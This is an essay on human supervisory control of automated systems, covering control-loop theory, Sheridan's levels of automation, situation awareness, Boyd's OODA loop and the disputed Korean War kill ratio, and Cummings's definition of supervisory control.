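# Human Supervisory Control: Being In, On and Out of the Loop of Automated Systems

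## What a control loop is and how automation enters it

In human supervisory control, a computer continuously runs a system such as an aircraft, a missile battery or a power station, and a person interacts with the computer only now and then. People who write about it usually describe the person's position relative to a loop. A person in the loop must act or approve before the system continues. A person on the loop watches a system that runs by itself, and can step in. A person out of the loop cannot step in, or no longer knows enough to do so usefully. The loop was originally the feedback loop of engineering, and these phrases are hard to use well without understanding it.

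### A pilot holding altitude

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a controller measures a process, compares the measurement with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces the idea from ancient water clocks to the regulation of steam engines, and then to nineteenth-century servomechanisms, which are powered devices that drive something to a commanded position. These devices steered ships and later stabilised aircraft.

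A pilot flying by hand wants to stay at 5,000 feet. The measurement comes from the altimeter, which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes as measuring height above a given pressure level. If it reads 4,980, the pilot compares that with 5,000, finds the aircraft 20 feet low and eases back on the controls. This moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, which raises the nose so that the aircraft starts to climb. As the needle nears 5,000, the pilot lowers the nose again to avoid climbing past the target. Stern's *Straight and Level flight*, a chapter of a flight simulator handbook, lists almost exactly this sequence, with glances at the heading and the wings in between. When a gust disturbs the aircraft, the cycle starts over. If the altimeter freezes, or the pilot looks away for long enough, nothing corrects the altitude and it drifts.

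Engineers describe a control loop with four quantities. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review written for NATO, uses *i* for the value wanted, *m* for the actual value, *e* for the error and *c* for the pilot's movement of the controls. The error is *e = i − m*. The pilot sees *e* and produces *c*, which changes *m* and therefore *e*.

The awkward component is the pilot, who flies differently in different aircraft. Some early researchers thought that this adaptability made a mathematical treatment almost impossible. It turned out to help. A practised pilot adjusts to the aircraft in such a way that the two together behave much the same whatever the aircraft is like. In its simplest form this result, the crossover model, amounts to

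rate of change of *m* at time *t* ≈ ω × *e*(*t* − τ)

The controlled quantity moves toward the target at a speed proportional to the error τ seconds earlier. τ is the delay in the pilot's response, typically a fraction of a second, and ω measures how strongly the pilot corrects. The equation holds approximately over the frequencies that matter most for stability. If ωτ exceeds π/2, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next error, and the aircraft swings up and down in growing oscillations.

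### Loops inside loops

The pilot in the example was in fact closing two loops. Between looks at the altimeter, the pilot checked the attitude indicator, which shows the angle of the nose against the horizon (the pitch). The outer loop compares altitude with 5,000 feet and sets a target pitch that should bring the aircraft there. The inner loop, which is faster, compares the actual pitch with the target and moves the elevator. McRuer and Krendel explain that both loops are necessary because an altitude loop closed around an unmodified aircraft seldom gives a stable, well-damped response, and feedback from pitch supplies the damping.

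Closing loops by hand adds to a pilot's workload and leaves less reserve for coping with the unexpected, which is a good part of the case for automation. Nothing in the structure requires a human to close the loops. McRuer and Krendel write that the aircraft's behaviour depends on which loops are closed, and that this is true "whether the closures are accomplished automatically or manually".

An autopilot closes some of these loops. To use its altitude-hold function, the pilot selects 5,000 feet on a panel and switches the function on. From then on, the autopilot subtracts the measured altitude from the selected one, calculates the pitch needed and moves the elevator with a motor. The pilot can let go of the controls and the aircraft will stay at that altitude.

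One loop still runs through the pilot, who has to judge whether 5,000 feet is the right altitude, check that the aircraft is there, and choose another altitude when the weather or terrain requires it. This loop takes minutes, while the elevator loop takes about a second. "Inner" and "outer" are relative terms. Altitude control, which is the outer loop when the pilot flies by hand, becomes an inner loop once the pilot only sets the target.

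A flight management system moves pilots another step away from direct control. This computer stores the planned route and data on the aircraft's performance, calculates the path and speeds for the flight, and can send targets to the autopilot one after another. The pilots enter and amend the plan but no longer have to supply every heading and speed.

Air traffic control forms a further loop outside the aircraft. A controller's main job is to keep aircraft separated by giving instructions to pilots. For example, the controller sees on a display that two aircraft will pass too close and tells the pilot of one to climb to 6,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction aloud and selects 6,000, the autopilot raises the nose, and the new altitude appears on the controller's display. This loop also consists of measurement, comparison, action and response, but the pilot and autopilot are links in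 it because the controller doesn't operate the aircraft's controls.

### Where "in the loop" came from

Engineers used "in the loop" to describe a human who closes a feedback loop, an idea with its background in gunnery. McRuer and Krendel date the start of the research to the early 1940s, when the theory of feedback control had matured and armies were acquiring complex weapons that worked only with a human operator. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in wartime England, pioneered the research by studying people aiming a power-driven gun at a moving target. He hoped that the operator's hand would respond to the aiming error in a roughly linear way, because engineers could then apply the existing theory of servomechanisms to the person as well as the gun. The response was linear enough to be useful. The speed of the handle depended on the size of the error and how fast it was changing,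 after a delay about as long as nerve transmission would explain. Researchers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site, independently took a similar approach.

The vocabulary followed within a few years. Beals (1952), in *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems*, called for engineers and bioscientists to work more closely together as machines grew more complex. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, based a design rule on the same view of the operator. They argued that people respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simple, so the machinery should handle the difficult dynamics and leave the human to act as a simple amplifier. They noted that the evidence covered at least short periods of activity, an important qualification for anyone who must do a simple task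 for hours. By 1974 McRuer and Krendel were using "pilot-in-the-loop" as the name of an established kind of analysis.

Manual-control engineers had been putting people into loops for decades before the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues drew a circuit of sensors and actuators that extends to include a human supervisor. The phrase is therefore older than *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests. That paper, an attack on loose talk of humans in loops, reproduces the drawing and suggests that it may be one of the earliest to show a loop.

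Their complaint about meaning is stronger. In a control loop, information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the actuators. When someone asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop", only the information travels, and normally nobody expects the person to do anything with it. The everyday phrase has lost the return path, and with it the thing that made the human necessary. A pilot flying by hand is in the loop in both senses, but a manager copied into an email is in it only in the weaker one. (The military strategist John Boyd's OODA loop, for Observe, Orient, Decide, Act, has a separate origin again, as a model of decision-making in conflict.)

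Even the engineers' sense of "in the loop" was narrower than the one now used in policy. It meant only that the circuit ran through a person, not that the person would approve each action or catch the machine's mistakes.

### From approval to veto

Once a computer can select actions as well as carry them out, we need to know more than whether the loop includes a person. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases: displays and controls, models of the whole closed loop including the operator, and computers that help the operator decide. The best-known product of the last phase is the ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Teleoperators are remotely controlled machines with sensors and, often, mechanical arms. Under water,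 the operator may have to work with a poor picture and a delayed signal, so it made sense to ask how much of the job to give to an on-site computer.

Later writers have reworded the levels. In substance the common version is this:

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
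| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
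| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Whatever those rules pass on |
| 10 | Selects and acts with no reference to the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the rest of the subject. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. Even if the computer, the proposal and the operator are identical, an operator who does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or unsure will hold up a level 5 system but let a level 6 system go ahead.

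The Patriot air-defence missile system has had a mode for each arrangement. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe them in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In the semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in the automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic. Its radar was known to show false targets when other Patriot batteries were close by, and 15 seconds was too short to rule those out and also establish whether a real aircraft was friendly. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission. Cummings and colleagues report the belief that problems in the automatic mode caused these incidents, but they also mention unclear procedures and the lack of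 any training standard, so the short veto window was probably not the only cause.

Lower levels of automation also have problems. Cummings and colleagues compare two displays in software for assigning missiles to missions. The level 2 display filtered detailed data, while the level 3 display showed the problem graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary results, military users generally found that the level 2 display gave them too much work, and they felt that the level 3 display left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully.

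The scale is a convenient way to say who acts by default, but it describes a whole cockpit poorly because it gives one number to a system that may need several. In the altitude example, the autopilot moves the elevator without needing approval, which is somewhere above level 6, while the choice of 5,000 feet may stay at level 1. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed this in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowing each stage its own level. Monitoring and flying can also be automated separately. Altitude hold flies the aircraft but still needs the pilot to monitor it, whereas a device that only warns when the aircraft strays from its altitude automates the monitoring.

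### Situation awareness

A pilot who holds 5,000 feet by hand almost always knows the altitude, because the task requires watching it. An autopilot holds the altitude whether or not the pilot knows what it is. Researchers therefore needed a term for knowing what is happening, as distinct from controlling it. They usually call this situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.

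These three levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley, and each builds on the one below. Suppose the altimeter shows 4,900 feet and falling while altitude hold is supposedly on. The pilot perceives the reading by noticing it, understands it by realising that the autopilot is not holding the altitude, and projects from it by foreseeing that the aircraft will soon descend into airspace the controller has given to someone else. A pilot who notices the reading but doesn't understand what it means has little reason to intervene.

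The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how a failure at the bottom can spread upward. As Cummings and colleagues recount, a pump failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. Nothing in the control room indicated that the valve was stuck. No instrument showed the coolant level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in another vessel, the pressurizer, and concluded that it was acceptable. Hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators had full authority to intervene throughout, but they fixed on several wrong explanations, disregarded some evidence that did not fit, and took actions that made things worse. Part of the core melted.

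Explanations based on awareness can be circular. An investigator can infer from an operator's mistake that awareness was lost, then blame the mistake on that loss. To avoid this, researchers have to measure awareness separately from the outcome, which is difficult. They can question people during a simulated task, but the questions may disrupt the work, and people who expect them may behave differently. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but according to Cummings and colleagues, the ratings reflect how people judge themselves more than what they know. When Cummings and colleagues wrote, researchers still disagreed about how closely awareness tracks performance.

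## Boyd's Observe, Orient, Decide, Act loop

John Boyd's Observe, Orient, Decide, Act loop is broader than situation awareness, which describes what someone knows about a situation. Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters in the Korean War, wanted to explain why one side in a fight keeps up with events while the other falls behind and can no longer make sense of them. In his loop, an actor repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts while an opponent tries to do the same.

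The idea is awkward to study because Boyd wrote so little down. Grant Hammond, one of his biographers, says in the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) that Boyd wrote one rather short piece and formally published nothing. Instead, he gave more than 1,500 briefings and frequently changed the slides after talking to an audience. To learn what he thought in a given year, a reader has to consult the dated slides and recordings.

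### From dogfights to war in general

The first of these documents is Boyd's *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (1976), a briefing dated 4 August 1976 that grew out of a small NASA contract shortly after he retired. It introduced what he called fast transients, and these depend on the energy of an aircraft. For each unit of weight, a fighter has energy

*E* = *h* + *v*²/2*g*

where *h* is altitude, *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With thrust *T*, drag *D* and weight *W*, the energy changes at the rate

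d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*T* − *D*)/*W*

When thrust exceeds drag, the aircraft can climb or speed up. A hard turn increases drag, so the aircraft loses height or speed.

Until about the late 1960s, fighter designers concentrated on gaining energy, according to *Fast transients*, a post on Slightly East of New, the website of Boyd's associate Chet Richards. Boyd thought a pilot also needed to lose energy quickly, for example by slowing so sharply that a pursuer flies past, and then regain it. A fast transient is a rapid switch between losing and gaining energy while outturning the other aircraft.

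On the next chart, Boyd claimed that whoever operates at a faster tempo than an adversary, or inside the adversary's time scales, will seem ambiguous and cause confusion and disorder. He meant this to apply to waging war as well as to dogfights. That is a very large step, because a "rate of change" in air combat can be calculated from the aircraft's energy and turning performance, but it is much less clear what it would be for an army. Richards, who admires Boyd, raises the same question and regards the next 11 years of briefings as elaborations of the theme.

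The longest of those briefings was *Patterns of Conflict*, which applied the idea to military history, including the German blitzkrieg and guerrilla war. The *John Boyd Collection*, Marine Corps University's archive of his papers, has a copy dated 20 October 1976 and marked as the fourth version. The briefing had 61 pages by May 1977, 131 by April 1979 and 194 by December 1986. For many people it represents the whole of Boyd's work, according to Slightly East of New's *New edit of Patterns of Conflict* (2012).

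### When orientation joined the sequence

Boyd's early loop had three parts. In May 1978, he spoke of an "observation-decision-action loop" in a talk on *Patterns of Conflict* in Springfield, Virginia. The talk is included in the Tactical Technology Center's *Proceedings of Seminar on Air Antitank Warfare*, and the military historian Stephen Robinson quotes the phrase from it in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*. The journalist James Fallows used almost the same phrase when he described Boyd's theory in the *Atlantic* in 1979.

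Boyd seems to have added orientation to the sequence between mid-1978 and the early 1980s. In the early 1980s, Roger Spiller of the US Army's staff college used the name "OODA loop" in a critique he sent to Boyd, and Boyd used it in his reply. *Patterns of Conflict* grew from 73 pages in July 1978 to 163 in April 1981, and searching the intermediate drafts could probably narrow the date.

The three-part wording alone is imperfect evidence, because Boyd's friend Franklin Spinney still used it in 1997, long after the four-part version existed. How Boyd divided his main example in 1978 is stronger evidence. Robinson reports that Boyd discussed the F-86's canopy under "observation" and its flight controls under "decision-action", which left no part of the example for orientation. Accounts in which Boyd works out a four-step loop from his flying in Korea attribute the finished theory to an earlier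 period.

### The 1995 diagram

Boyd's full diagram of the OODA loop appears in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, a very short briefing dated 28 June 1995, which he revised in January 1996. The boxes in the 1995 version run from left to right, with several paths back, whereas most people who have seen the loop have seen it as four boxes in a circle. Marine Corps University also holds drawings of the loop that Boyd made in 1993 for an instructor at Nellis Air Force Base.

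To observe is to take in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's own actions. To orient is to make sense of all this. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, so a decision is a guess about what will work and acting on it shows whether the guess was right. For a fighter pilot with an enemy aircraft ahead, the paths work roughly like this:

| Path | Boyd's name for it | Example |
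|---|---|---|
| Observe to orient | Feed forward | The pilot sees the enemy's wing drop and takes it for the start of a left turn |
| Orient to decide | Feed forward | That reading suggests cutting across the turn |
| Decide to act | Feed forward | The pilot chooses to do so and rolls left |
| Orient to act | Implicit guidance and control | The pilot rolls left out of habit, without weighing alternatives |
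| Orient to observe | Implicit guidance and control | Expecting a left turn, the pilot looks where it will lead |
| Decide to observe | Feedback | Having chosen a move, the pilot watches for signs that it suits the situation |
| Act to observe | Feedback | The pilot sees and feels how the aircraft responds |
| Act to observe, by way of the outside world | Unfolding interaction with environment | The enemy reacts to the roll, and the pilot sees the reaction |

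All of this goes on at once. The pilot does not stop looking in order to decide, or stop interpreting in order to turn.

Orientation is the only box with a path to each of the other three. Boyd put five things inside it: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and "analyses and synthesis", meaning taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces. His favourite illustration of this was the snowmobile, which someone could imagine by combining a skier's skis, a boat's motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a tank's treads. A person who could do the same with the fragments of a confusing situation would come up with moves that fit none of an opponent's categories.

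Boyd had made orientation central well before 1995. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing he developed between 1982 and 1987, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point where a commander concentrates the main effort, because orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act. Two pilots with equally good eyesight can watch the same aircraft lower its nose, and one sees an enemy fleeing while the other sees an enemy gaining speed for a climb. Deciding faster will not help the first pilot, who has misread the move.

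Implicit guidance and control lets an actor skip the explicit decision. A practised pilot who recognises a situation can go straight from orientation to action, and needs to decide explicitly only when experience supplies no ready answer. Boyd wanted organisations to work the same way. Soldiers who have trained together and see a situation alike can act without waiting for a commander to analyse it and send orders. This saves a lot of time and leaves the enemy fewer messages to intercept or disrupt.

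Skipping the explicit decision saves time but removes a chance to notice that the interpretation is wrong. An actor with a bad orientation then makes the wrong move sooner. Because orientation also directs attention, the actor may not look for the evidence that would correct it. The operators at Three Mile Island, who fixed on wrong explanations and disregarded evidence that did not fit, are a fair example of this second problem, although they had no opponent.

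### Getting inside an opponent's cycle

In a simplified example with invented times, a MiG-15 is behind an F-86 Sabre, and the MiG pilot needs three seconds to see a turn, understand it and settle into a matching turn. The Sabre pilot breaks left at time zero and reverses to the right at two seconds. At three seconds the MiG is established in its left turn, but the Sabre has been turning right for a second. The MiG pilot now sees the reversal and starts to match it, which takes until six seconds. The Sabre pilot turns left again at five seconds, so the MiG's right turn is also out of date when the MiG pilot completes it.

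The Sabre pilot is inside the MiG pilot's cycle, in Boyd's phrase, because each of the MiG pilot's responses fits a situation that has already passed. The MiG loses some of its position behind the Sabre with every reversal, and after a few reversals it may slide out in front. A delayed feedback loop behaves similarly, since a correction that arrives too late adds to the next error. Unlike a pilot holding an altitude, though, the MiG pilot faces an opponent who chooses the disturbances and their timing to defeat him.

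Boyd expected the effects to build up in the pilot's mind as well as in the geometry of the fight. A pilot whose moves keep failing stops trusting what he sees, then hesitates or panics. Richards (2018) quotes a definition by Nissestad that captures this mental effect: operating inside the loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend it.

The MiG pilot in the example can also escape without reacting faster, because the MiG could outclimb the Sabre. If he recognises the pattern after the first reversal, he can stop following the turns, pull up and come back from above when it suits him. This one decision, even if made slowly, removes the advantage of the Sabre pilot's fast turns. The example therefore supports Boyd's emphasis on orientation better than it supports the popular version of his theory, in which whoever cycles fastest wins. Hammond complains in Brown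 and Osinga that this misreading is widespread, when Boyd's own list of what a force needs was variety, rapidity, harmony and initiative. Commanders also sometimes gain by waiting, if the delay lets them act under better conditions.

### The Sabre, the MiG and the kill ratio

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from the same two aircraft. In a 1977 Air Force interview, Boyd said that F-86s had shot down about 11 MiG-15s for every F-86 lost, a figure rounded from a range of 10 to 14. The official figure was usually 10 to 1. Such a high ratio puzzled him, because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and was at least as good in a sustained turn. American pilots were generally better trained, but he did not think training could explain such a large gap.

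His explanation was that the Sabre's bubble canopy gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, "just like power steering in a car", made it easy to go from one manoeuvre to another. The Sabre pilot therefore saw and acted sooner, so the MiG pilot fell behind and became disoriented. Robinson thinks this story did much to spread the theory, and he cites Fallows, the reformer William Lind and the strategist Colin Gray among those who relied on it. Robinson had accepted the 10 to 1 ratio in his own 2021 book on Boyd, but the aviation historian Michael Hankins later corrected him.

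Later historians have lowered the ratio by different amounts. Among the figures Robinson collects, Kenneth Werrell's is 8.2 to 1, and Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, who trust logistics records more than pilots' claims, arrive at about 5.8 to 1. Thomas Cleaver puts it between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1 and calls the old figure propaganda. He points out that the Air Force did not count a badly damaged Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again, and that by 1952 the Air Force was crediting kills on film that did not show the MiG going down. Michael Napier declines to give a ratio because Sabres fought only MiGs, while the MiGs also fought bombers and many other types, so counting only the Sabres distorts what happened.

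If Cleaver is right, Boyd had no anomaly to explain. If Dildy and Thompson are right, the Americans still had a clear advantage, but the breakdown of their figures weakens Boyd's explanation of it. The Sabres' kill ratio was only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against all other MiG units, though the Sabre's canopy was the same in both cases. The main difference was who flew the MiGs, which suggests that training and experience, the factors Boyd thought insufficient, account for most of the advantage. The controls are an uncertain cause in any case, because the early F-86A lacked the more responsive hydraulic system of the later E and F models.

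Some of the MiG losses had little to do with dogfighting. Almost half of the MiGs that two Soviet divisions lost between January and August 1952 went down while taking off or landing, when American pilots were waiting above their airfields. Others flipped into a spin at very high speed because of a design flaw. A 1955 report noted that many of the MiGs credited to Sabre pilots had crashed, or their pilots had bailed out, without the Sabre firing. Robinson thinks the design flaw probably explains many of these cases. They could also be read as the clearest examples of the mental collapse Boyd described, but nobody can now question the pilots to find out.

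Boyd flew during a favourable part of the war. He arrived on 27 March 1953, four months before the end, and flew 29 missions, about a third of a normal tour. American numbers were high by then and the Soviet pilots had become cautious. One set of figures from the 1980s puts the kill ratio at 4.9 to 1 up to December 1952 and 20 to 1 in the last six months.

None of this refutes the OODA loop itself. When Spiller wrote that the loop was founded on combat over Korea, Boyd replied in a note that it came from anomalies in the flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototypes that competed in 1974. His wider argument also used the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976 and the German defeat of France in 1940. But the theory can no longer rely on the ratio from Korea, which made it appear to rest on measurement, and the other examples offer no such number. Robinson observes that the recent detailed histories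 of the Sabre and the MiG don't use the OODA loop at all.

### Is it too vague to be wrong?

In *Flying Camelot*, his 2021 book on the fighter pilots and reformers around Boyd, Hankins objects more generally that the loop is vague enough for both supporters and critics to find what they want in it. He thinks it is one of many ways to describe how people ordinarily learn and make decisions, and not an especially profound one. He doesn't call it incorrect, and he grants that many fighter pilots find it useful.

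Boyd's defenders reply that critics are attacking a summary of his ideas. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who knew Boyd, writes in the foreword to Brown's *A New Conception of War* (2018) that others reduced a rich set of ideas to four words. He compares the loop to a famous formula by the mathematician Euler, which is short but means little to someone who doesn't know the mathematics behind it. Richards concedes that Boyd was not the first to appreciate initiative, but passes on Nissestad's narrower claim that Boyd was the first to see that many kinds of successful tactics share one mechanism, distorting the enemy's sense of time.

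This reply works against some criticisms. One sceptic, whom Frans Osinga quotes in his thesis on Boyd, calculated that an army division's OODA loop would last at least 36 hours, because a division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. He concluded that there is no OODA loop, because armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only now and then. This is a good argument against a loop drawn as four boxes in a circle, but it comes close to describing Boyd's 1995 diagram, in which the steps overlap and much of the action bypasses the decision.

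This reply is weaker against Hankins. The fuller version of the theory is more interesting than the slogan but harder to test, because orientation includes everything from genes to recent news, and any outcome will fit some account of it. The reasoning easily becomes circular, as it does in explanations based on lost situation awareness. We infer that the winner was inside his opponent's loop because he won, then use that to explain why he won. Avoiding this would require measuring how quickly and how well each side understood events, separately from the result, which was never done for the Korean example. The loop seems most useful as a list of places where a decision can go wrong, which is roughly how working pilots use it.

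### One actor and an opponent

The loop describes how one actor makes decisions against an opponent. The actor can be a pilot or a whole division, and the diagram is the same for both because it doesn't specify who or what performs each step. For example, a Patriot missile battery detects an object, classifies it, decides to launch and fires, whether the operator has to approve the launch or can only veto it. Boyd's four steps fit both modes, so when the US Air Force used OODA in its 2009 plan for drones, it had to take its account of the human's role from elsewhere.

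## Human supervisory control and Cummings's definition

Engineers at MIT had been working on the human's role since the early 1960s. They wanted a person on Earth to operate a mechanical arm on the Moon, but the distance delayed communication. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and the same time to return, so an operator who moves the controls sees the arm respond about 2.6 seconds later.

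### Moving an arm on the Moon

The crossover model gives a rough estimate of the effect of this delay. In the model, the loop becomes unstable once ωτ exceeds π/2, where ω is the strength of correction and τ is the total delay. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, ω can be as high as 6.3 per second. If the signal's round trip to the Moon raises the delay to 2.85 seconds, the limit falls to 0.55 per second. The operator must then correct less than a tenth as strongly to keep the arm from swinging back and forth.

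In practice people stop trying to steer continuously. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much longer a simple task took when they delayed the signal. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then tried simple and complex tasks, and found that most operators hit on the same strategy by themselves. They moved a little, stopped, waited to see the result and moved again. Each movement is "open loop", meaning that no feedback arrives while it is under way, so the delay can't feed one error into the next. The price is time. Leaving out the operator's reaction times, the task takes roughly

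*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N* × *D*

where *T*₀ is the time without delay, *N* is the number of waits and *D* is the round-trip delay. Ferrell could predict completion times accurately from data he had taken with no delay at all.

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds on the bench and the operator stops eight times to wait for feedback. On the Moon, the task takes about 41 seconds, which is tolerable. When Mars is at its farthest, a signal's round trip takes more than 40 minutes, so the same task takes over five hours.

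The operator can save time by waiting less often. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote end that could make limited decisions while a person supervised it "from home base". If the arm can detect a block by touch and close its fingers without help, the operator sends one command and waits once.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested this at MIT in the same year. His subjects turned two knobs to steer a pair of fingers on a screen, picked up a block and put it in a hole. They could also run three automatic routines, for grasping and lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. The knobs had no effect while a routine ran, but the subject could switch it off at any time.

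Supervising had some advantages when the task was hard to do directly, though it took more training than direct control. The routines made the task less demanding to watch, but did less to speed it up. McCandlish also observed anecdotally that people wanted to see the picture while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended. The task was two-dimensional and involved one block, so the results are limited evidence of how supervision would work in a cockpit.

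### The supervisor's five tasks

The word "supervisor" comes from a comparison with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. A computer can take the place of the staff. Sheridan divided the supervisor's remaining work into five tasks, all of which can be seen in a hypothetical flight from Lisbon to Dublin.

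| Task | What it means | On the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide what the automation should do and when it should stop | The pilots choose a route around a storm, a cruising altitude and an airport to divert to |
| Instruct | Program the plan into the computer | They enter the route in the flight management system and select an altitude for the autopilot |
| Monitor | Watch the automation work and adjust its targets | They compare position and fuel with the plan, and select a lower speed when the air gets rough |
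| Intervene | Break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or take control | The aircraft doesn't level off at the selected altitude, so a pilot disconnects the autopilot and levels it by hand |
| Learn | Use the experience to plan better | A tailwind left them too high near Dublin, so next time they plan to descend earlier |

Sheridan and Hennessy use "monitoring" more broadly than everyday speech does. They count a pilot who selects a lower speed as monitoring, because the automation is still flying the aircraft toward a target. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop itself.

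The tasks also repeat at different speeds. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small adjustments in quick succession. The supervisor returns from intervening to instructing after a longer interval, as when the pilot has levelled the aircraft and sets up the autopilot again. The return from learning to planning is the slowest and may not happen until the next flight to Dublin. The list is still in use. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise AI coding agents, starts from the same five tasks but replaces "instruct" with "teach".

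Sheridan and Hennessy also separate two levels of computer. One takes instructions from the person and presents information to them, and the other works on the task. The flight management system and the autopilot are roughly such a pair. One computer of the first kind can direct many of the second. In the last stage of Sheridan's six-stage history of remote control, a single person supervises several processes, each with its own computer. He expected designers of artificial intelligence to try to automate planning too, which might leave the person only to decide what is good and what isn't.

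The division of tasks between humans and machines varies from system to system. In a nuclear power station, an extreme abnormality electronically triggers the main safety systems, which might, for example, insert boron rods into the core. The operators then take the follow-up actions. They manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

### The definition, clause by clause

Missy Cummings, who directed MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory in the 2000s, applied this framework to military systems. In their chapter on networked warfare, Cummings and colleagues define human supervisory control as a process in which a human operator "intermittently interacts with a computer" connected to a controlled process or task environment. The operator receives feedback from that process or environment and sends it commands.

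Much of what people often call Cummings's definition is Sheridan's. He was one of the chapter's three authors, and the diagram beside the definition is credited to his 1992 book. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes the book's own definition, in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and get information from it continually, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" around the process. The chapter's version is shorter and easier to remember, but it omits the computer's role in closing a control loop.

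Taken one at a time, the clauses exclude different things.

*A human operator.* This excludes a system that runs with nobody assigned to it.

The phrase "intermittently interacts" excludes the pilot who flies by hand and the gunners whom Tustin studied. It is the most important clause and also the vaguest, because it doesn't specify how long the gaps between interactions must be. A sensible test is what happens during a gap. If the pilot lets go for a minute and the aircraft stays at 5,000 feet, something else is closing the altitude loop. Sheridan worded this more carefully in 1992, requiring only the programming to be intermittent. An operator who stares at a screen for a whole shift and touches it twice clearly fits his definition, but fits the chapter's only if staring doesn't count as interacting.

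*With a computer.* A ship's captain giving orders to a helmsman is excluded, even though supervising people is where the term came from.

*Receiving feedback.* This excludes someone who programs a machine and walks away with no means of finding out what it does.

*Providing commands.* An airline passenger who follows the flight on a seat-back map gets feedback but can't send commands. Wilson and colleagues would say the passenger is in an information loop but not a control loop.

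The phrase *a process connected to that computer* excludes software that only gives advice. If a program works out the best altitude and the pilot flies there by hand, the program is not controlling the aircraft. But Cummings and colleagues also list mission planning as an example of supervisory control, and a planning program may have no live connection to any aircraft or missile, so they seem to apply the definition more loosely than they word it.

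Cummings's definition describes how a person, a computer and a process are connected. It does not mention permission or specify what happens if the person does nothing. A Patriot operator therefore fits the definition both when the system needs the operator's approval to fire and when it fires unless the operator vetoes.

### A thermostat, a drone and a power station

A digital household thermostat satisfies every clause of the definition. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, it measures the room temperature and switches the boiler on and off, and the person feels the result and occasionally changes the setting. An old thermostat with a bending metal strip doesn't qualify because it contains no computer. Sheridan and Hennessy would probably accept the digital thermostat as a trivial but genuine case, since they accept a lift operator who presses a button to stop the doors closing on a passenger,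 when the "computer" is a few relays. One could still argue that including the thermostat makes the definition too broad. It lacks complexity, which Sheridan and Hennessy name as a principal characteristic of these systems, along with partly independent action. In a complex system the supervisor can't be aware of everything at once, and this causes nearly all the hard problems of supervision, but the chapter's definition doesn't mention complexity.

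The drone is harder to classify. Its pilot moves a joystick continuously while watching a video picture, and a computer turns the stick movements into motor speeds. Because the interaction isn't intermittent, this is manual control by the chapter's definition. Sheridan and Hennessy's broader sense of supervisory control would include the drone, because it only requires the computer to turn the operator's commands into detailed actions, or a mass of data into a usable display. Their strict sense requires the computer to close a loop itself and act on new information without the operator's approval.

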